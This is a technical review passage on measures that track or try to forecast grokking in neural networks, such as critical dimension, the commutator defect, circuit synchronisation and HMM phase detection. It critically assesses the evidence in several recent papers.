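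Local complexity typically fell, rose and fell again. The second fall began before late generalisation and before late gains in accuracy on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool the network. In plots by Humayun and colleagues, the folds moved away from the data and gathered near the boundary between classes. They conclude that this migration causes grokking, but they have no theory of why it happens so late. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) likewise calls the theory of these dynamics a major open problem, even for shallow networks.

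The distance r needs tuning, since each layer distorts the neighbourhood around the input. In one image network, the distortion grew almost exponentially with depth unless r was at most 0.014, and for a larger one the team used 0.0001. The architecture also matters, as local complexity kept rising in a ResNet18 with batch normalisation trained on ImageNet. The theory covers only piecewise-linear networks. Humayun and colleagues saw a similar curve in a modular-addition transformer with GeLU activations, but GeLU is smooth, so the sign changes don't mark folds. Even for ReLU networks, *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?* (2022) argues that the density of flat pieces is a poor measure of complexity, partly because it grows with model size.

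### Measures of the outputs

Output measures avoid having to choose a layer. Prediction entropy, for example, measures how undecided a network is. For an input x and answer probabilities p_c(x), it is

−Σ_c p_c(x) ln p_c(x),

averaged over a set of inputs. It doesn't require labels. The lookup table for addition modulo 113, which treats all answers alike on new pairs, has an entropy of nearly zero on training pairs and 4.73 on held-out pairs. The contrast reveals the memorisation even to someone who doesn't know the correct answers. But a network that is confidently wrong on new pairs would also have an entropy near zero.

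Another approach is to disturb the network and measure how its outputs change. In *Tracing the Path to Grokking*, Salah and Yevick (2025) trained a small network to add modulo 53. At each checkpoint, they tested it 100 times, each time with a random 30% of units switched off, and recorded the variance of its test accuracy. The variance was close to zero during memorisation, rose as generalisation began, and returned to nearly zero afterwards. They describe the rise as a precursor of grokking. However, because accuracy lies between 0 and 1, its variance can be at most m(1 − m) when its average is m, which is 0.01 at an average of 1% and 0.25 at 50%. The variance must therefore be small before and after the transition, so a peak in between adds little information beyond the accuracy curve.

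*Tracking Training Phases in Compositional Learning with Task-Agnostic Measures* compares 53 other summaries. An output measure alone cannot show whether a wrong answer comes from poor hidden activations or from a final layer that maps good ones to the wrong output.

### Separating the encoder from the readout

Chou and colleagues address this by splitting a network in two:

f(x) = W·φ(x).

The encoder φ maps an input to the last hidden activations, and the readout matrix W maps those activations to logits. Four kinds of measure are tracked on both training and held-out inputs.

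The critical dimension measures how robustly the encoder separates the labels. Suppose we project the activations onto m random dimensions, and let p(m) be the probability that a linear boundary still separates the groups. Then

N_crit = Σ (1 − p(m)), summed over m from 1 to the width of the layer.

This is roughly the number of random dimensions at which separation succeeds half the time, so lower is better. In practice, Chou and colleagues compare two labels at a time, using 30 activations from each.

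A toy example in the paper shows why the method uses random projections. Two clouds of points have centres at +2 and −2 on one axis and a spread of 1 along it. The best linear boundary classifies 97.7% of points correctly, regardless of the clouds' spread along the second axis. When the points are projected onto a line 45 degrees from the first axis, accuracy is still about 97.7% if the spread along the second axis is 0.1, but only 58% if it is 10. The critical dimension is lower for the narrow clouds because many different readouts can separate them.

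Four measures of the label groups' geometry are used to explain changes in the critical dimension. Radius measures how far the activations for one label spread, and dimension measures how many directions they spread in. Centre alignment measures how similar the directions of the groups' centres are, and axis alignment measures how parallel the directions in which the groups spread are.

The probe gap compares the network's readout with a linear probe, a new linear classifier trained on the same activations while the encoder stays fixed. If the probe does much better on held-out inputs, the encoder's activations contain useful information that the readout isn't using well.

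Kernel-label alignment compares two tables covering every pair of inputs. For two classes, K_ij is the dot product of the activations for inputs i and j, and Y_ij is +1 if their labels match and −1 if they don't. After centring the activations,

alignment = Σ K_ij·Y_ij / √(Σ K_ij² · Σ Y_ij²).

The name comes from the neural tangent kernel, which describes how a training step on one input changes the output for another. With a squared loss and a readout that starts from zero, the numerator is proportional to how quickly the loss would initially fall if only the readout were trained. Chou and colleagues acknowledge that this holds only approximately in their networks, where the encoder keeps changing and the loss is usually not squared loss.

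Alignment measures how prominent the useful information is in the activations, so it can be low even when the classes are separable. Suppose four inputs have activations of +1, +1, −1 and −1, matching their labels, which gives an alignment of 1. Adding a second activation of +3, −3, +3 and −3, unrelated to the labels, lowers alignment to 0.11, although the first activation still separates the classes perfectly.

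The geometric calculations take about a minute of processor time per checkpoint, or three hours for a run with 200 checkpoints.

### Slow encoders and biased readouts

Chou and colleagues trained a transformer and an MLP (a plain network without attention) on addition modulo 113, permutation composition and sparse parity, with three seeds for each combination. Their addition data contains each pair of different numbers in only one order, which rules out the early gains that Merrill's group traced to learning that a + b equals b + a. The parity transformer grokked in only one of its three runs, so its averages are weak evidence about grokking.

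The experiment tested the lazy-to-rich account of grokking by Kumar and colleagues, in which a network first fits the data with nearly fixed features and only later learns better ones. Strictly interpreted, this account predicts that the critical dimension will stay flat until generalisation begins. Instead, it fell gradually. Before held-out accuracy started to rise, the critical dimension had already completed 20% to 80% of its total fall on training inputs and 5% to 50% on held-out inputs.

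Generalisation is taken to start when held-out accuracy passes 5% of its eventual maximum (or 60% accuracy for parity, where guessing gives 50%). This threshold is low enough that the early improvement is hard to dismiss as part of the transition. But the percentages for early improvement also include the period before training accuracy reached 100%, so they overstate how much happened on the plateau. The curves are more direct evidence, since they show the permutation MLP's critical dimension falling throughout the plateau. This rules out completely frozen features, but a looser version of the lazy-to-rich account, with slow early feature learning, would fit the same data.

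For the readout, alignment was higher on training inputs than on held-out ones, so its updates helped more with examples the network had already seen. In the permutation MLP, this difference peaked around when training accuracy reached 100%, then shrank towards zero as the network generalised. For most combinations of task and architecture, it was largest on the plateau. Chou and colleagues conclude that the encoder improves slowly throughout training while the readout adapts quickly to the training set, and that held-out accuracy rises once the encoder catches up.

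Control runs without grokking had a much smaller difference. Five of the six controls also used more training data, which alone could reduce the difference. The modular-addition transformer is the cleanest comparison because its control used the same amount of data and changed only the starting scale of the readout and the learning rate tied to it. The paper's appendices contradict each other on whether a large scale encourages or suppresses feature learning, which matters for anyone repeating the experiment.

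The training and held-out versions of each geometric measure usually rose and fell together, with correlations between their changes close to 1. The corresponding correlations for loss and accuracy were often negative. The agreement between the geometric measures on training and held-out data suggests that researchers could monitor the encoder using training data alone, but this agreement weakened around the transition, when it would be most useful.

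### The MNIST diagnosis

In the small-sample MNIST run, the encoder changed in the opposite direction. The probe's accuracy fell during the plateau while the critical dimension rose. The gap between training and held-out accuracy was also much larger for the network itself than for the probe, which indicates that the readout was overfitting. These warning signs and the delay both disappeared when Chou and colleagues used starting weights of the usual size instead of six times that size, and 10,000 training images instead of 1,000. They conclude that the apparent grokking was an artefact of the training setup.

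The disappearance of the delay is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because similar changes to the starting weights and the amount of data also removed the delay from modular addition and permutation composition, which Chou and colleagues treat as genuine grokking. MNIST differs from those tasks in that its encoder got worse during the plateau, while theirs improved. An MNIST curve that looks like grokking therefore does not necessarily test the same process. The control also changed the starting weights and the number of images together, so it doesn't show which of the two damaged the encoder.

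The comparison with a support vector machine also needs caution. Support vector machines typically reach 98% accuracy when trained on all 60,000 images, so the network's 80% may be lower partly because it trained on only 1,000. The falling probe accuracy is the best evidence for the diagnosis and doesn't depend on this comparison.

The control was cleaner for epoch-wise double descent, in which held-out accuracy rises, drops and recovers during training. Giving up to 20% of the CIFAR10 images the wrong labels produced this pattern. While held-out accuracy dropped, the critical dimension rose, and a probe tested on correct labels beat the network's own readout. During the recovery, the activations aligned better with the wrong labels than with the correct ones. Correcting the labels, with no other change to the recipe, removed both the drop and the warning signs.

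### What probes and geometry can establish

An accurate probe shows that information is available in the activations, but not that the network uses it. For example, if a hidden neuron encodes the correct answer but the readout gives it a weight of zero, a probe could score perfectly by using that neuron even though the neuron doesn't affect the network's output. Even when the probe and the network are equally accurate, they may depend on different directions in the activations. Researchers can test whether the network depends on the probe's direction by removing it from the activations and checking whether the network's answers change.

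In a transfer test, Chou and colleagues froze networks trained to add and fitted probes to predict a − b instead. Late in training, the probes did better on networks that had grokked than on the control networks. None of these networks had been trained to output a difference, so the probes' success is not evidence of how the networks add.

Many algorithms can also produce the same geometric improvement. If the last layer maps all pairs with the same sum to one point, and the points for different sums are well separated, the critical dimension will be low whether the earlier layers used the Clock or the Pizza algorithm. A lookup table could produce the same clusters on training inputs alone.

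Chou and colleagues found a geometric difference between architectures. Radius and dimension fell in both MLPs and transformers, but centre alignment rose and axis alignment fell in MLPs, while the reverse happened in transformers. They suggest that such differences can help distinguish algorithms, but their evidence is limited because they compared architectures rather than networks known to use different algorithms. Their modular-addition MLP also starts by adding the two embeddings, so it would be perfectly symmetric in its two inputs under the test that Zhong's group used to identify the pizza algorithm, whatever its later layers did. Their account of axis alignment is also inconsistent, because in the main text they write that an increase improves separability but then count a decrease as an improvement. The appendix supports the second version.

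In response to the objection that geometry can't identify an algorithm, Chou and colleagues argue that it can guide the search for one. It could, for instance, help researchers choose which checkpoints to analyze in detail, or show when a readout problem has hidden steady progress in the encoder. As a first step, they computed the critical dimension separately for every pair of answers. The resulting maps developed visible patterns during training, which differed between networks that grokked and those that didn't. They don't explain these patterns and haven't yet used them to find a circuit. Their measures also cover only the last hidden layer, whereas the steps that distinguish the clock algorithm from the pizza algorithm happen earlier in the network.

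## Testing whether a measure gives advance warning

Several of the measures described so far begin to change before held-out accuracy does. To use such a change as a warning, a researcher needs a rule for deciding when the measure has changed, and that rule must not trigger in runs that will never generalise.

### How to run the test

A fair test takes six steps:

1. Date the transition by a threshold chosen in advance, such as 98% held-out accuracy at three consecutive checkpoints.
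2. Date the measure's signal by a rule chosen in advance, using only the checkpoints available at that point in training.
3. Include runs that never generalise. In practice "never" means "not before training stopped", so report when it stopped.
4. Report lead times together with false alarms (signals with no transition afterwards) and misses (transitions with no signal beforehand). A more sensitive rule gives longer leads but more false alarms.
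5. Apply the rule to runs that played no part in choosing it.
6. Change the measured quantity during training and see whether the outcome changes.

The measure should also beat trivial alarms, such as one that goes off at step 1,000 in every run or one that goes off when training accuracy reaches 100%. In a typical grokking run, both go off before the transition, so a positive lead time is easy to get.

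False alarms matter most when success is rare. Suppose a rule raises an alarm in 90% of the runs that will generalise and in 20% of those that won't. If half of all runs generalise, 82% of the alarms are right, but if only 5% generalise, 19% are right. Grokking experiments often use settings in which nearly every run succeeds, so almost any alarm looks reliable.

### The commutator defect

Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, proposes a mechanism-agnostic signal called the commutator defect. It measures how much the order of two training batches matters. Starting from a checkpoint, take a gradient step on batch A and then one on batch B, and call the resulting weights θ_AB. Go back to the checkpoint, take the steps in the opposite order, and call the result θ_BA. Then

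D = ‖θ_AB − θ_BA‖ / (‖η g_A‖ · ‖η g_B‖),

where η is the step size and g_A and g_B are the two batches' gradients at the checkpoint. If the gradients didn't change from place to place, the order would make no difference and D would be zero. For small steps the numerator is about η²‖H_B g_A − H_A g_B‖, where H_A and H_B are the matrices of second derivatives, which describe how the loss curves. Xu takes the median over five pairs of batches, so each reading requires 20 forward and backward passes.

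Xu interprets a large defect as a sign of curvature, but the formula also responds to the size of the gradients, as the following original calculation shows. Take a network with a single weight w, and let the losses on the two batches be identical parabolas centred at 0.1 and −0.1. The defect is then exactly

D = 0.2 / (|w − 0.1| · |w + 0.1|).

The defect is 0.002 at w = 10 and 0.2 at w = 1. It rises a hundredfold, although the curvature is the same at both points, because the gradients are a tenth as large at w = 1. Making both parabolas twice as steep wouldn't change the defect. Gradients also shrink when a real network fits its training data, so a rising defect may partly reflect memorisation. The curvature of a real network changes too, so we can't tell from the one-weight example how large this effect is in practice.

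The measure comes from Xu's earlier work on six arithmetic operations modulo 97, where Xu reported leads of 600 to 1,600 steps. The 2026 paper adds two tasks. In SCAN, a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions, and Xu trained it on 2,048 examples. In Dyck-1, a network predicts the nesting depth at each position in a string of 24 parentheses, and Xu trained it on only 50 strings.

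The transition is the first time held-out accuracy reaches 98% for three consecutive evaluations. The signal is the first reading above both 20 and ten times the baseline, which is the median of the first three readings. Both thresholds come from the modular-arithmetic work, so Xu had fixed the signal rule before testing it on SCAN and Dyck-1.

| | SCAN | Dyck-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 13 | 16 |
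| Runs that generalised | 12 | 15 |
| Of these, runs with an earlier signal | 11 | 15 |
| Step of the transition | 1,700 to 115,000 | 1,200 to 68,000 |
| Lead time in steps | 800 to 112,000 | 200 to 65,000 |

The signal came first in nearly every Dyck-1 run. The paper's text puts the number at 14 in some places and 15 in others, but its run-by-run results list 15.

### Comparing the defect with a clock

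Xu also fits a power law to the lead times. On SCAN, the lead is about 0.149 · t^1.18 (R² = 0.990), where t is the step of the transition. The exponent is 1.13 on Dyck-1 and 1.27 on modular arithmetic. Xu argues that the defect is most useful in slow runs, because an exponent above 1 means the warning covers a larger share of training.

An alarm set to go off at step 1,000 in each of the 11 SCAN runs would have lead times that follow nearly the same power law, with an exponent of 1.21 and an R² of 0.985. (This calculation uses the transition steps in Xu's results; repeating it with the actual signals reproduces the published exponent of 1.18.) The alarm's exponent is above 1 because the lead is the transition step minus the signal step, and subtracting 1,000 removes more than half of a 1,700-step run but less than 1% of a 115,000-step run. The power law is therefore not evidence that the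 defect contains information about the coming transition.

Individual runs also show little sign that the signal's timing predicts the transition's. At a learning rate of 0.001 on Dyck-1, the signal came at step 200 for all three seeds, but the transitions came at steps 2,900, 4,400 and 7,500. Because readings were taken every 100 steps, the reading at step 200 is also part of the baseline that the rule compares it with. At a learning rate of 0.0001, the seed with the earliest signal (step 1,000) had the latest transition (step 44,000), and the seed with the latest signal (step 13,500) had the earliest transition (step 29,000).

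The length of the lead also depends a lot on how the transition is dated. One Dyck-1 run has a lead of 2,700 steps under the 98% rule, but 400 steps in another part of the paper, which dates the transition to the first time accuracy reaches 95%. At the highest learning rate, accuracy crossed the 98% line more than 80 times in each run. One of these runs first reached 98% at step 900, the same step as its signal, but didn't hold it for three evaluations until step 11,900, so its lead is either zero or 11,000 steps depending on which date is used.

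Xu reports no false positives in six control runs without weight decay, but this means only that none of them generalised. A false alarm would be a control in which the defect crossed its threshold, and Xu doesn't report how many did. Xu does report that curvature grew by a factor of 30 to 50 in modular-arithmetic controls that never grokked. If that figure refers to the defect, those runs easily met the tenfold part of the rule. The run-by-run results also omit the two runs in the main experiments that failed to generalise. Even if none of the six controls had raised a false alarm, the true rate could be as high as 39%, at the 95% confidence level. As with the synergy peak that Clauw's group proposed, the weight-decay setting already separates these controls from the successful runs before training starts.

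Two other signals in the paper show why a new task is a stricter test than a new seed. The share of the weights' movement that lies along a single direction starts to fall before the transition on modular arithmetic and Dyck-1, but on SCAN it keeps rising during and after the transition. Results from the first two tasks alone might have suggested that it was a general precursor. The other signal measures how much the product of two attention matrices depends on their order. It peaked at step 600 in all three Dyck-1 runs examined and at step 1,500 in all three SCAN runs, whether generalisation followed at once or more than 2,000 steps later.

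### Changing the curvature

Xu also tried four interventions on training. Two were meant to increase the defect, by giving the weights one large push or by repeatedly adding noise. The other two were meant to reduce it, by removing or penalising the part of the gradient outside a low-dimensional subspace found from the path of an earlier run.

| Intervention | Modular arithmetic | SCAN | Dyck-1 |
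|---|---|---|---|
| None | Generalises | Steps 9,500 to 17,500 | About step 2,900 |
| One large push | No effect | No transition before training stopped | About step 1,500 |
| Repeated noise | No effect | About step 8,500 | About 40% sooner |
| Remove the outside part of the gradient | No transition | About step 28,500 | About step 4,500 |
| Penalise the outside part | No transition | No transition before training stopped | Delayed |

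Xu concludes that this motion outside the subspace is necessary for grokking on all three tasks. That is too strong for SCAN and Dyck-1, where networks still generalised without the outside part of the gradient. One would also expect learning to slow when most of the directions in which the weights can move are blocked, whether or not the defect has any special role. None of the conditions controls for this by removing an equally large, randomly chosen part of the gradient.

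The speed-ups are less certain. Xu reports that noise made SCAN 32% faster than the fastest unmodified seed, but a drop from 9,500 steps to 8,500 saves only about 11%. In the main experiment, three ordinary runs at the same learning rate needed only 6,500 to 7,200 steps. On Dyck-1, the slowed run's 4,500 steps fall within the unmodified seeds' range of 2,900 to 7,500. The large push took 1,500 steps, fewer than any unmodified seed needed at that learning rate. On modular arithmetic, where researchers know most about the circuit, increasing the defect changed nothing.

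### Circuit synchronisation

Circuit synchronisation, the extent to which a layer's neurons share one frequency, has also been reported to precede grokking. The first version of one paper described it as a causal precursor. Truong quotes that version's result for modular addition, where synchronisation preceded grokking by roughly 500 to 3,000 steps, with a mean of about 1,700. The current version, *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis* (Sivasankar, 2026), withdraws the causal and predictive claims and no longer relies on the modular-addition results.

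The original significance test compared the measure with shuffled data, but the shuffled scores hardly varied (their standard deviation was at most 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁶), so the test was meaningless. The causal claim came from an experiment that changed the weight decay after the neurons had synchronised, which did not change synchronisation itself.

Sivasankar then ran new experiments with 20 seeds on each of nine tasks. The revised measure averages each neuron's activation over all inputs with the same answer, finds the frequency that is strongest in those averages, and counts how many neurons share the most popular one. If that share is s and there are R possible frequencies, the score is

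(s − 1/R) / (1 − 1/R),

which is 0 for an even split and 1 for complete agreement. For tasks such as composing permutations, representations take the place of frequencies. The signal is a score of at least 0.5, held for 500 steps, that also exceeds the scores of 95% of untrained networks. Sivasankar fixed this rule before the main runs.

The measure requires the answers to be in a suitable order, as modular multiplication shows. Modulo 7, the successive powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. Listing the answers in this order, called discrete-logarithm order, turns multiplication into addition of positions. Counting from 0, for example, 2 is at position 2 and 6 is at position 3, and their product, 5, is at position 5. If a network multiplies by using this structure, its activations form regular waves when the answers are in discrete-logarithm order but look scrambled when they are in numerical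 order.

Sivasankar scored the same activations in three orders. The table gives the mean time between the signal and the transition, over the runs in which a signal occurred.

| Modulus | Discrete-logarithm order | Usual order | Random orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 1,960 steps before | 2,311 steps after | 2,929 steps after |
| 97 | 1,237 steps before | 1,327 steps after | 1,143 steps after |
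| 113 | 405 steps before | 2,306 steps after | 2,300 steps after |

A researcher could therefore report a lead or a lag from the same networks, depending only on the order in which the answers were listed. The discrete-logarithm order reached the threshold first in 59 of the 60 networks, partly because untrained networks already score higher in this order and so start closer to the fixed threshold. When Sivasankar instead required the same rise above the untrained level in every order, the discrete-logarithm order still came first in at least 16 of 20 networks for each modulus.

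Finding structure sooner did not make synchronisation a good predictor of the transition. In all 179 runs that grokked, the network memorised its training data before the transition, with a longer average lead than synchronisation on every task. The correlation between the times of synchronisation and transition was only 0.18 (comparing ranks within each task). In eight of the nine tasks, the gap between the two varied more across seeds than the transition step did. For multiplication modulo 97, the standard deviation was 1,110 steps for the gap and 549 for the transition step. Adding the average gap to the synchronisation step would predict the transition less accurately than always using the task's average transition step.

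Only one of the 180 runs failed to grok, so these experiments can't estimate a false-alarm rate. The new version also includes no experiment that directly alters synchronisation. In an earlier test on a single modular-addition network, deleting the layer that Sivasankar measures reduced accuracy by 11.9 percentage points, whereas deleting any other component reduced it by at least 88. The synchronised neurons may therefore accompany the main computation but contribute little to it.

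### When a measure settles after the transition

A measure can also keep changing after held-out accuracy has risen. Truong studied this with the effective rank of the embedding in two-layer networks that add or multiply modulo 59. He trained the networks for 200,000 steps while holding the overall weight norm at a fixed multiple of its value at the transition in ordinary training.

The two cases mentioned earlier had almost equal ranks at the transition, but their ranks differed more than threefold after long training. Their multiples were 1.00 and 1.05. The rank at the transition was also misleading when the norm was not fixed. With ordinary weight decay, the median rank fell after the transition from 37 to 18 on addition and from 23 to 3 on parity.

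Truong dates the transition to when the median held-out accuracy across seeds reaches 90%, and compression to when the rank has completed 90% of its remaining fall. Compression followed the transition by a median of 18,000 steps on addition and 17,000 on multiplication, about as long as the networks took to generalise. Requiring 80% or 95% of the remaining fall instead gives lags between 10,500 and 25,500 steps.

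This definition can only produce a lag, though. It starts looking for compression after the transition and counts only the fall that is still to come. A rank that had already made nearly all of its descent would still get a late date. Truong also reports a number without this problem, the share of the total fall that is complete at the transition:

share = (initial rank − rank at the transition) / (initial rank − final rank).

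The share was 0.87 in a transformer without LayerNorm, a component that rescales activations to a standard mean and spread. Adding only LayerNorm reduced it to 0.25. In the two-layer network it was 0.66. Some of the compression therefore came after the transition in all three networks, but most of it did so only in the transformer with LayerNorm. This also helps explain why Truong disagrees with Yunis and colleagues about whether compression coincides with generalisation or follows it. When 87% of the compression is complete by the transition, it can be described either way, depending on whether one dates it by its main fall or by its end.

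It is unclear why LayerNorm has this effect. Truong tested and rejected one natural explanation, that LayerNorm makes the network insensitive to the scale of its activations, which would leave more of the compression until later. Before running the test, he wrote down that he would accept the explanation only if a network with just the rescaling, applied to the embedding, had a share below 0.40. The share was 0.90. These comparisons used few seeds and at most 60,000 steps, and the direction of the LayerNorm effect is better supported than its size.

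Waiting until the end of training doesn't fully solve the problem, because a value that looks final can still change. In some of the two-layer networks with weak weight decay, the rank stayed near 22 for a while after the transition, then dropped to about 4 as the weight norm roughly doubled. A researcher who stopped on that plateau would have mistaken 22 for the final value. Truong's procedure therefore checks that the rank has levelled off. He also reports that new runs exposed one of his own mistakes. The correlation between the norm setting and the time of compression on addition was 0.95 on a small set of settings, but 0.29 on a larger set.

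### When generalisation collapses

Held-out accuracy can also fall long after a network has grokked. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, Prakash and Martin (2026) repeated two familiar experiments but trained far past the usual stopping point. Their MNIST network had as many training images and the same enlarged starting weights as Golechha's, but no weight decay. Its held-out accuracy peaked after about a million steps and then fell to around 50% by ten million, while training accuracy stayed perfect. In a modular-addition transformer, held-out accuracy averaged 97% in the generalising phase and 68% in the later one. Both later accuracies are well above chance, which is 10% on MNIST and less than 1% on addition modulo 113, although the abstract describes both declines as a collapse to chance.

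Prakash and Martin looked for the collapse using two measures from WeightWatcher, a tool that Martin develops. Both measures can be computed from the weights alone.

The heavy-tail exponent α describes how quickly large eigenvalues become rare. For a weight matrix W whose longer side is N, the tool takes the eigenvalues λ of WᵀW/N, which are the squared singular values of W divided by N. It then fits a power law to the upper end of their distribution:

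density ∝ λ^(−α).

Doubling λ makes eigenvalues 16 times rarer when α = 4 but only four times rarer when α = 2, so very large eigenvalues are more common with the lower α. In the theory behind the tool, an α above about 5 or 6 indicates a nearly random layer, 2 is ideal, and anything below 2 indicates overfitting. The estimate of α is sensitive to where the fitted tail begins, and each hidden layer here has at most 200 non-zero eigenvalues.

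To look for correlation traps, the tool shuffles all the entries of a weight matrix and recomputes the eigenvalues. If M is the matrix's shorter side and its entries have variance σ² and no extreme values, random-matrix theory puts nearly all the eigenvalues below

σ²(1 + √(M/N))².

An eigenvalue far above this limit is called a trap. Shuffling destroys any pattern in the weights' arrangement, so a trap must come from their values, for example a few weights that are very large in magnitude. In the first layer of the collapsed MNIST network, the most extreme weight was about −14.78. That weight alone makes the largest eigenvalue at least 14.78²/784 ≈ 0.28, but the limit would be about 0.06 if the other weights had kept their starting spread.

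The values for the MNIST network's first two layers were as follows.

| | Before generalisation (10⁵ steps) | Near peak accuracy (10⁶ steps) | After the collapse (10⁷ steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| α, first layer | 5.0 | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| α, second layer | 2.9 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Traps, first layer | 0 | 0 | 7.5 |
| Traps, second layer | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Traps with weight decay, first layer | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Traps with weight decay, second layer | 0 | 0 | 1 |

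Both measures clearly distinguish the collapsed network from the one at peak accuracy without using any held-out data, but this is not advance warning. According to the paper, the traps appear as accuracy begins to fall, and α drops below 2 just after the fall. The average α near peak accuracy is also 2.9, compared with the theoretical ideal of 2.

The runs with weight decay are close to a false alarm, because both layers contained traps even though accuracy declined only slightly. Perhaps only a large number of traps is a warning sign, but the count of 7.5 has a spread of 5.6 across runs, which makes it hard to set a threshold. On modular addition the exponent moved in the opposite direction, rising to about 3.1 in one example. A rule that accepts any departure from 2 is easier to satisfy than one in which the direction is specified in advance.

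Prakash and Martin found that the weight norm and Golechha's three measures did not detect the collapse. Activation sparsity kept rising much as it had before generalisation, and its values were similar at peak accuracy and at the lowest point of the collapse. Approximate local circuit complexity stayed nearly flat until some noise at the very end, and absolute weight entropy did not change distinctly as accuracy fell. A measure can therefore track a network's progress towards generalisation but fail to indicate when generalisation is lost.

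The comparison omits a simpler measure, the size of the largest weight. The traps seem to come from a few outsized weights, so a measure like the largest weight change, which Barak's group tracked, might detect the collapse with much less computation. The first layer offers some evidence of what these weights do. Its strongest input pattern changed from noise to a smooth ring near peak accuracy, then to a shape like an 8, which Prakash and Martin interpret as memorisation of a particular kind of training example. One could test whether the large weights cause the collapse by limiting the size of the weights from the peak onwards and seeing whether accuracy still falls.

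### The need for independent tests

The papers by Xu, by Sivasankar, by Truong, and by Prakash and Martin are all preprints with one or two authors, and none reports an independent replication. Some also rely on their authors' earlier work. Xu's thresholds and modular-arithmetic results come from Xu's previous papers, and Martin co-developed both WeightWatcher and the theory it uses.

Replication would require fairly few resources. Xu has published the code and estimates that all the experiments take about 24 hours on a single Apple computer, and Truong has released his analysis tools with sample data. The most valuable addition would be a large group of runs that fail under the same settings as the successful ones, with a record of when any signal appeared in each. Without these runs, nobody can tell how often the measures give false alarms.

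## Comparing general measures with a known circuit on the same runs

Researchers can test a mechanism-agnostic measure more strictly on a task whose circuit they know. They compute the general measure and the circuit-based ones at the same checkpoints, then check whether the general measure changes when the circuit does. In the main run that Nanda and colleagues analysed, a good general measure would change at around epochs 1,400 (when memorisation ends), 9,400 (when cleanup begins) and 14,000 (when cleanup ends).

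We can score a measure by how well its boundaries agree with these dates. Suppose it puts boundaries at epochs 1,500, 5,000 and 9,300, and we accept errors of up to 200 epochs. Two of its three boundaries match real ones, and one of the three real boundaries has no match. Precision and recall are therefore both 2/3, which gives an F1 score of 0.67.

Matching dates alone is a weak test, though, because the ordinary loss curves already show all three dates, so a measure that copied those curves would get a perfect score. A more demanding test would compare the general measure with excluded loss during circuit formation, while training and test loss both stay flat. It would cover many seeds and include control runs that never generalise.

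A measure that passed this test would respond either to the circuit's formation or to something that accompanies it in that kind of network. We can't tell which from agreement alone, since weight decay, for example, can shrink the weights and weaken the memorised solution at the same time. The reference can also be wrong, for instance if it uses another run's key frequencies, and a measure that correctly detected the learning would then score low. A reference also exists only for tasks that researchers have already reverse-engineered, where they least need a general measure.

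### Cutting a curve into phases

Comparing dozens of measures requires an automatic way to find the phases in a curve. A hidden Markov model (HMM) treats a sequence of readings as the output of a system that moves between a few hidden states. In a Gaussian HMM, the readings in each state follow a normal distribution with its own mean and spread, and the system moves between states with fixed probabilities. Fitting the model means finding the means, spreads and probabilities that make the observed readings most likely. The fitted model then assigns each checkpoint to a state, and an unbroken stretch in one state is a phase.

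Suppose a measure has these values at nine checkpoints:

10, 10, 9, 7, 10, 9, 6, 6, 5.

Suppose the fitted model has a high state with mean 10 and a low state with mean 6, both with a spread of 1, and a 95% chance of staying in the same state from one checkpoint to the next. The last three readings clearly belong to the low state. The 7 at the fourth checkpoint is also about 55 times as likely in the low state as in the high one. But entering the low state for one checkpoint takes two switches, which together are 19² = 361 times less likely than staying in the high state. The model therefore treats the 7 as noise and places a single boundary, after the sixth checkpoint. If the chance of staying were 80%, the two switches would be only 16 times less likely, and the model would place three boundaries.

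*Multimodal Hidden Markov Models for Persistent Emotional State Tracking* (2026) shows how large this effect can be in conversations. On 57 consultations, a plain Gaussian HMM produced an average of 21.11 emotional shifts per consultation, while a "sticky" version, which favors staying in the same state, produced 5.33. The plain version fitted the data slightly better by the usual statistical criterion, so a good fit doesn't guarantee sensible phases.

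Gaussian HMMs also suit measures that jump between levels better than measures that change steadily. A measure that rises in a straight line throughout training has no phases, but a two-state model will split it into halves and a four-state model into quarters. This is a drawback for progress measures, which are supposed to change smoothly.

### Hidden Markov models of training runs

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, used Gaussian HMMs to study how random seeds affect training. They used 40 seeds per task. At each checkpoint they computed 14 statistics of the weights, including layer norms and the mean and variance of the singular values. They rescaled each statistic to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then fitted one HMM to all 14 together. They chose the number of states with a criterion that penalises extra parameters, computed on a held-out 20%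 of runs.

One of their tasks replicated the modular-addition experiment. In the HMM's starting state, training loss fell to nearly zero while held-out loss rose, so memorisation happens in this state. All runs later reached the same low-loss state, but by different routes. The runs that went there directly generalised soonest, and their L2 norm fell by 1.68 standard deviations on the way. On the slower routes, the first drop in the norm was either smaller (0.59) or larger (2.08).

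Hu and colleagues call a state a detour if some runs skip it and runs that spend more time in it tend to converge more slowly. For modular addition, the share of time that a run spent in each state explained 97.7% of the variation in when it converged. They acknowledge that this isn't a forecast, because the calculation uses the whole run. The relationship is also partly true by construction, because among runs of equal length, a network that spends longer in the states before generalisation must generalise later.

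The states also depended on the training recipe. When Hu and colleagues added layer normalisation and used smaller batches, the network learned modular addition about 30 times faster, and runs from every seed followed the same route. On CIFAR-100, runs of an image classifier had all followed a single route, but they followed different ones when the researchers removed normalisation and residual connections (shortcuts that carry activations past a layer). Phases that fit one recipe may therefore describe another poorly, even on the same task.

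Their HMM found memorisation without any information about the circuit. But they fitted it to all the statistics together, so the experiment doesn't show how well any single statistic would recover the phases.

### Fifty-three measures and overlapping transitions

*Tracking Training Phases in Compositional Learning with Task-Agnostic Measures* compares 53 individual measures, taken from the weights, activations or outputs, by fitting Gaussian HMMs to their trajectories. The tasks are modular addition and a new multilingual version in which each language has its own share of the training data.

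These shares control how much successive transitions overlap, probably because more training data shortens the delay before generalisation, as it does in ordinary modular addition. The languages' transitions would overlap if their shares were similar and happen one after another if their shares were very different.

Networks trained on several tasks together often learn them one after another. Xu (2026), in *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*, trained networks on three modular operations together and found they generalised on multiplication first, then squaring, then addition, with consistent delays across seeds. The gaps between such transitions can be short, so a measure that works only on well-separated transitions would have limited use.

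All 53 measures recovered the phases less well once the transitions overlapped. Prediction entropy, PCA effective dimension and the LLC (an estimate of how much room the weights have to move before the loss rises) ranked near the top most consistently. The abstract does not give the size of their lead over the other measures.

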